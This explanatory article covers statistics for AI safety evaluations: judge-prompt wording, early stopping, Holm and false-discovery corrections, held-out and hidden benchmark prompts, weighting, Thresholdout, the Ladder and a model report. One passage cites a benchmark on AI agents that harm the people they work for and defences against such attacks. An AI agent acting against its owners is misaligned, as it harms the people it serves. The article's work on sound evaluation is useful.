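| Instructions to the judge | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4-6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, neutral, third wording | 26.6% | 19.4% | 7.2 points in Sonnet's favour |
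| Claim by claim, expert persona, first wording | 7.9% | 5.8% | 2.1 points in Sonnet's favour |
| Overall verdict, expert persona, first wording | 15.0% | 16.8% | 1.8 points in GLM-5's favour |

A paired test on the first row would almost certainly be significant, and one on the third row might point the other way. An analyst who tried several wordings could therefore choose between "safer" and "no safer" without collecting new responses. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording is most accurate. Sonnet was also judging its own responses. Larger differences were less sensitive to wording, and DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe model under every wording.

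Evaluators also choose how to present the questions and extract the answers. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three compressed open-weight models on five benchmarks related to alignment, varying the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the scoring method among options from existing practice. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order depending on the settings. On XSTest, the 48 combinations of settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models. Some of these reversals are probably noise between models of similar quality, since each benchmark had only about 300 items, but an evaluator could still exploit them by choosing the settings that gave a favourable result.

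Scoring mistakes can similarly survive because people check surprising results less carefully when they like them. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of a study of six models, describes two scoring problems that the researcher caught by reading responses by hand. A bug in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. A keyword-based refusal detector, a common tool, would have created or reversed five findings. The researcher had also recorded predictions in advance, and three of the five directional ones were wrong. Without that record, it would have been easy to present the surprising results as what the researcher had predicted.

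### Adding prompts until the result is significant

A team may also choose when to stop. Suppose it tests 80 prompts, checks the p-value against the usual two-sided 5% threshold, and adds 80 more if the result isn't significant, up to 400. If the configurations are equally safe, the chance that at least one of the five checks gives a significant result is about 14%.

Five independent tests would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each check includes all the earlier prompts. With ten checks it is about 19%, and a team willing to continue forever would eventually get a significant result with certainty. (The exact test does somewhat better at the early checks, when there are few discordant pairs.)

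Early stopping also exaggerates the size of the improvement. With 10% disagreement, the first 80 prompts contain about eight discordant pairs. Only an 8–0 split is significant in the exact test, so a team that stops there because the result is significant will report a gain of 10 points, whatever the true gain is.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance, and may lose that coverage if the team uses the data to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that keeps its stated coverage however often the team checks the results.

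*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and prior beliefs but not on the reason for stopping. It suggests stopping when the estimate is precise enough rather than when the result is significant. This removes most of the temptation to stop at a favourable result, because a precise estimate can favour either configuration. But the Bayesian approach does not guarantee that the false positive rate will stay at 5%, so a team that wants that guarantee still needs a sequential method.

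All these methods assume the prompts arrive in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle the samples but does not by default. If a file groups its prompts by harm category, a team that stops early may have tested only the first few categories.

### Holm and false-discovery corrections

A team that knows every comparison it made can adjust for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 system prompts, a variant's one-sided p-value must be 0.0025 or lower to count as significant. A variant with 40 discordant pairs would need a split of at least 30 to 10, a gain of 5 points. The 32–12 split in the running table has a one-sided p-value of 0.0018, so it would still be significant as the best of 20 variants but not as the best of 30.

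Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, and it is at least as powerful as the Bonferroni correction. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The 5% limit holds however the tests are correlated.

A false-discovery correction allows more errors in exchange for more power. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × i/m. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is no greater than this threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. On average, at most 5% of the significant results are false, provided that the tests are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way.

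With five harm categories, the methods can give quite different answers:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant categories** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

A false-discovery correction suits a team scanning many categories to decide where to look more closely. Holm's method is more appropriate for a public claim that a model is safer in a named category, because even one false claim is a problem.

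Blum and Hardt used paired tests to compare the top entry on a Kaggle competition's public ranking with each of the next nine. Several differences looked significant before a Bonferroni correction, but afterward only the entries ranked eighth and ninth still differed significantly from the first. The correction applies here because the ten entries were fixed before the tests, and the tests used data that had played no part in choosing them.

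Step-by-step editing breaks that condition. Dwork and colleagues point out that correcting for many tests is easy when the full list is known and does not depend on the held-out data, but that such corrections do not apply when each test depends on earlier results. The team that tried 20 edits in sequence saw 20 results, but different results would have led it to different system prompts. Because it decided whether to keep or drop each edit, it could have ended up with any of 2²⁰ (about a million) versions. A valid Bonferroni correction has to cover all of them, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00000005. Even a 24–1 split among 25 discordant pairs would not be significant at that threshold.

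That count is correct only if those 20 yes-or-no decisions were the only way the results influenced the system prompt. Once the team has written new instructions after reading the failed responses, nobody can list all the versions it might have written. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a related problem with automated tuning, in which a method built to score a fixed pool of prompts gave clearly biased estimates when an adaptive tuner had produced the shortlist.

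Corrections for multiple comparisons also do not change the estimated improvement. The best of 20 equally safe variants still appears about 3 points better, whatever threshold the team applies to its p-value. Nor can corrections repair a test set full of the old configuration's failures or a judge that treats the two configurations differently, because those errors would also affect a single planned comparison. If an analyst tries six judge wordings but records only one, the correction will not account for the other five.

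## Designs and corrections that restore a valid comparison

A team that has edited its system prompt after reading failures on the test prompts cannot correct the p-value from those prompts, because it cannot list every version it might have written. It can still test the final version on prompts it did not use for editing.

### Held-out prompts

Before running the held-out prompts, the team freezes both configurations, the judge and the analysis, including the number of prompts and the version of McNemar's test. It then runs each configuration once and reports the result, whatever it is. This removes the false gains from tuning, because the held-out prompts did not influence what the team chose to test. All wordings of one request must go on the same side of the split between tuning and held-out prompts. If the team reads the results and edits the system prompt again, it needs new held-out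 prompts for the next test.

Splitting the prompts reduces the test's power. If the team tests on only half of the 400 prompts, the expected counts fall from 32 and 12 to 16 and 6. The expected z falls from 3.02 to 10/√22, or 2.13, and the chance of a significant result drops from about 85% to 57%. The 95% interval for a five-point improvement widens to between 0.5 and 9.5 points.

An even split is often wasteful, since the development prompts don't need to produce a significant result. Holding out 340 of the 400 prompts would keep the power at about 80%, but the team would have only 60 for choosing among variants, so it would choose worse ones more often.

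Holding out prompts removes the effect of tuning but not of selection, so held-out prompts must also come from the target population. Suppose the team takes a new batch of role-play prompts and direct requests, keeps the ones that the old configuration fails, and runs both configurations on them. Nobody tuned on these prompts, but the expected rates are again 34% and 16%, even though both configurations have a rate of 25% on the whole pool.

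### Hidden prompt sets in public benchmarks

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, applies the held-out design on a large scale. It has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential official prompts for grading, both drawn at random from one pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting. Its rules require an advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. It also keeps details of the judge secret so that developers cannot build a copy of it into their products as a filter.

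Because the two sets come from one pool, a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably overfitted to them. With an unsafe rate of 10%, chance would produce a gap of more than about 0.8 points only one time in 20. Ghosh and colleagues omit scores from their paper because MLCommons may update them, so they report no measured gap. The split may also have a weakness, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of one seed. If the random draw put variants of the same seed in both sets, a system tuned on the practice set would have an advantage on the official one.

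The benchmark also needs new prompts as old ones become familiar. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a system for refreshing the prompts and checking that they are diverse enough to resist overfitting.

A private test set can be small. *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, assigns 10% of its 440 tasks to tuning, 60% to a public test and 30% to a private one. The private test has 132 tasks, but the 440 tasks are versions of only 110 base behaviours, so the private test may cover only about 33 distinct behaviours.

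Published gaps in accuracy between public and new prompts are hard to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. Across all 1,445 prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B was significantly more accurate than each of the others on McNemar's test. But its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public sources and 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. That may explain part of the gap, but the two sets also contained different kinds of prompts. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research, and 135 of the 145 called for a refusal, while the public set included hundreds of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy differed by only 6.5 percentage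 points between the two sets.

Small hidden sets produce large gaps between public and hidden scores by chance. In the AI agent competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), four entries with the top public score of 72.73 lost between 9.09 and 18.18 points on hidden scenarios, and another entry gained 18.18. The paper credits worked examples for the smallest of the four losses. But these scores and changes are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each set had about 11 scenarios. Losses of 9 and 18 points would then differ by a single scenario.

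Larger benchmarks outside safety give mixed results. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning across several domains, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private scores across 47 configurations. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests the use of software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks, and most models did better on the public ones, by up to 9.6 points. A gap shared by two models cancels out when they are compared, and may only mean that the public tasks are easier. But the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones, so a comparison on the public tasks would favour OpenAI's models by 4.6 points more than one on the private tasks. *MCP-Atlas* treats this as a reason to keep watching, not as evidence of contamination, which is sensible given how few models it covers.

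If an evaluator has to send hidden prompts to a developer's servers, the developer could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that addresses this by running tests inside cryptographically secure environments.

### Failures from both configurations

Sometimes the only available prompts are ones on which the old configuration failed. Rerunning both configurations on them removes the part of the bias that comes from chance failures, and requires one more run of the old configuration. The prompts can still be biased because the two configurations have different weaknesses, which the team can address by collecting failures from both configurations.

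In the role-play example, 500 failures of the old configuration contain about 400 role-play prompts and 100 direct requests, and 500 failures of the new one contain about 100 role-play prompts and 400 direct requests. The combined set has about 500 of each kind, and both configurations have an expected unsafe rate of 25% when run on it again.

This works because the two configurations' unsafe probabilities vary equally from prompt to prompt. When they don't, some bias remains. In the earlier pool with two equally common kinds of prompt, the old configuration's unsafe probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, and the new one's were 0.4 and 0. Both have an overall unsafe rate of 20%, but on the combined failures the expected rates are 27.5% for the old configuration and 35% for the new one, which favours the old configuration. Collecting failures from both sides is therefore clearly better than using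 one side's failures, but it does not guarantee a fair test.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the team knows how likely each prompt was to enter the set, it can correct for the selection by weighting each prompt by the inverse of that probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

In the role-play example, a prompt enters the set when the old configuration fails it, which has a probability of 0.4 for role-play and 0.1 for direct requests. The weights are therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.1 = 10. On fresh runs of the old configuration's 500 failures, the expected results are:

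| | Role-play | Direct requests | Weighted total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 400 | 100 | 400 × 2.5 + 100 × 10 = 2,000 | |
| Old configuration unsafe | 160 | 10 | 160 × 2.5 + 10 × 10 = 500 | 25% |
| New configuration unsafe | 40 | 40 | 40 × 2.5 + 40 × 10 = 500 | 25% |

The false 18-point gap is gone. For a test, let w be a prompt's weight and d its difference score (+1, −1 or 0). The statistic is

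z = Σ w d / √(Σ w² d²)

With equal weights, this is McNemar's z. Unequal weights reduce precision because a few heavily weighted prompts dominate the sum. The effective number of prompts is (Σ w)² / Σ w², which here is 2,000²/12,500, or 320 instead of 500.

The selection probabilities are hard to know. A prompt's chance of selection here is its probability of an unsafe response under the old configuration, which the team would have to estimate from repeated runs. A prompt with a probability of 0.02 would produce no failures in ten runs about 82% of the time, and its estimated weight would then be infinite. Setting the probabilities in advance is much safer, as in the earlier example where the team kept every failure and a random third of the passes.

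Weighting cannot recover prompts that had no chance of selection. Suppose the pool also contained 1,000 coding requests that the old configuration always handled safely. None of them would be selected, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The old configuration's failure rate over all 3,000 prompts would be 16.7%. The new configuration's failure rate could be anywhere from 16.7%, if it also handled every coding request safely, to 50%, if it failed them all. The results on the selected prompts would be the same in every case.

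### Thresholdout and the Ladder

A team that wants to keep editing may be unable to collect a new set after every round. Two algorithms let it reuse a held-out set by limiting what the team learns from each use. Both assume that the team sees only the numbers the algorithm releases and never reads the held-out responses.

Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. The team can ask it any question that has an average as its answer, such as a variant's unsafe rate, and it proceeds as follows:

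1. Calculate the answer on the development prompts and on the held-out prompts.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, report the development answer.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out answer with some noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Most answers then show only that the two sets agree, so the team learns little about the held-out prompts and can hardly overfit to them. In a simulation with pure-noise data, a threshold of 4 points and 10,000 held-out examples prevented the overfitting that had produced an accuracy of 63%.

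Thresholdout is of little use with a few hundred prompts. The theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out prompts to guarantee, with 95% probability and a budget of one, that all 20 answers are within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, but looser settings also fail on small sets. If the team splits the 400 prompts into halves, the difference between the improvements measured on the two halves has a standard error of 3.3 points. A threshold of 4 points would therefore use up a unit of budget by chance on about a fifth of the questions, and a much higher threshold would hide gains of the size the team is looking for. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives another error bound for Thresholdout, but with a 4-point threshold and 95% confidence, that bound is at least about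 18 points, however large the set.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition rankings. It keeps a record of the best score so far and handles each new submission in three steps:

1. Calculate the submission's score on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the best score by more than a set step, release the new score, rounded, and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

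In the version without a fixed step, the improvement must exceed one standard error of the paired difference. In the earlier example of 20 useless edits that each changed four labels, one standard error is two prompts. A 3–1 split is a net gain of exactly two prompts, so it fails and only a 4–0 split counts. This lowers the expected false gain to 1.25 points, from 3.75 for a team that kept every 4–0 and 3–1 split.

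The Ladder's formal guarantee is much weaker than this. With 400 prompts and 20 submissions, the error bound is more than 40 points. Blum and Hardt also describe their use of the significance test as mainly heuristic, because later submissions depend on earlier results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same would apply to five engineers who each run their own Ladder on the same prompts and share what they learn.

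A safety team can reasonably use the Ladder to decide which edits to keep, but still needs unused prompts for the final p-value.

### Inference conditional on selection

When a team can state its selection rule exactly, it can account for that rule when computing the p-value. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes controlling the error rate among the tests an analyst actually performs. In its example, scientists measure many quantities with standard normal noise but test only those whose estimate is more than 1 away from zero. With the usual cutoff of 1.96, they reject about 16% of the true null hypotheses they test, not 5%. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

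The 400-prompt table has a chi-square p-value of 0.0026. Suppose the team would have reported the comparison only if the p-value was at most 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, only 5% of comparisons would be reported, so the p-value conditional on reporting is 0.0026/0.05, or 0.051. A reader who sees only a team's significant comparisons should adjust their p-values by about this much.

Holding out prompts is a special case of this approach, since it ignores everything in the development half. Fithian and colleagues show that this usually wastes information, and propose "data carving", which discards only the information used for selection. Suppose the team tests 200 prompts and runs another 200 only if the first z is above 1, and each half gives a z of 2.13. The one-sided p-value is 0.017 from the second half alone and 0.0013 from all 400 prompts without adjustment. The carved p-value, which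 uses all 400 prompts but conditions on the first z being above 1, is 0.008.

This gain in power requires no extra prompts, but it depends on the team having followed a precise rule, such as continuing if z was above 1. Reading the failures and rewriting the instructions does not qualify, because nobody can calculate how likely different data were to lead to the same rewrite.

### Running a configuration against itself

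A team can also measure its false positive rate directly by running its whole procedure, including prompt selection, the choice among variants and the final test, on two copies of the old configuration. One copy stands in for the new configuration, and each "variant" is another run of the same system. Any significant gain is therefore false, and a valid procedure that tests at the 5% level should produce one in about 5% of repetitions or fewer.

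If the procedure reuses the labels that selected the prompts, nearly every repetition will show a large gain. If it picks the best of 20 variants and tests that variant on the same prompts, about a fifth of repetitions will show a significant gain on a two-sided test at the 5% level. Both copies should run with the same batch size and software as the real comparison, because Kadadekar found these settings can change safety labels.

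Comparing an unchanged model with itself once is not enough to estimate the rate of false gains. Xu and colleagues found that a stricter counting rule gave no false gains in one such comparison, but a rate of 5.8% over 110. Even 20 comparisons without a false gain would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. If the true rate is 5%, 100 comparisons should usually give between 1 and 9 false gains.

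Running 21 copies on 400 prompts 100 times would take 840,000 responses. The team can reduce this to 12,000 by storing 30 responses per prompt and drawing from them at random for each repetition.

The control compares two copies of one configuration, so it cannot detect selection on specific weaknesses, which both copies share. The role-play procedure, with both configurations run afresh, would pass this control and still give a false 18-point gap between two different configurations. A useful extra check is to collect the new configuration's failures and test both configurations on those. If the winner changes, the result depends on which configuration's failures the team collected. Neither check reveals a judge that applies different standards to the two configurations.

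### A report on one comparison

Some papers already disclose how their test sets relate to their tuning. *Owner-Harm* (2026), on agents that harm the people they work for, states that its 450-scenario benchmark was built after the defence had been optimised and is not held out. It gives more weight to an outside benchmark, on which the full defence blocked 4 of 27 attacks and the baseline blocked 1. That priority is right, but the outside benchmark is too small to show whether the full defence is better. Even if the full defence also blocked the one attack that the baseline blocked, the two would differ on only three attacks, all in favour of the full defence, and the p-value would be 0.25.

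Readers need similar details for claims that nothing got worse. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a regression on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. Readers need the discordant counts, b and c, and the confidence interval to judge how large the regression could still be.

Suppose a team plans its comparison so that it can hold out 400 prompts without giving up any power. Its report could look like this:

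| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Configurations | Same model weights, sampling settings and filters; old and new system prompts, both frozen before the test |
| Target population | Single requests that the service's filter flagged as harmful in October |
| History of the prompts | 800 distinct requests drawn at random, with 400 for development and 400 held out; none removed because of a result |
| Variants tried | 20 system prompts on the development set; one on the held-out set |
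| Development result | 7-point improvement for the chosen variant |
| Held-out result | Both unsafe 28, only old unsafe 32, only new unsafe 12, neither unsafe 328 |
| Unsafe rates | Old 15%, new 10% |
| Difference | 5 points, 95% interval 1.8 to 8.2 |
| Test | Exact two-sided McNemar test, chosen in advance; p = 0.004 |
| Same-configuration control | 4 significant gains in 100 repetitions |
| Check on the judge | People relabelled 100 random responses per configuration; for each, the judge had wrongly flagged two and missed one |
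| Claim | For flagged requests like October's, the new system prompt lowers the rate of responses that this judge labels unsafe, by an estimated 5 points |

The held-out p-value needs no correction for the 20 variants, because the team tested only one of them on the held-out set. Comparing the seven-point development result with the held-out result shows how much of the apparent gain remained, but the team should not quote the seven points as the improvement.

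The check on the judge is the weakest part of this report. It covers only 100 responses from each configuration, so the judge's false flags could still differ between them enough to move the measured gap by about 4 points, which is most of the improvement. The team should have people label more responses before it drops the words "that this judge labels unsafe" from its claim.
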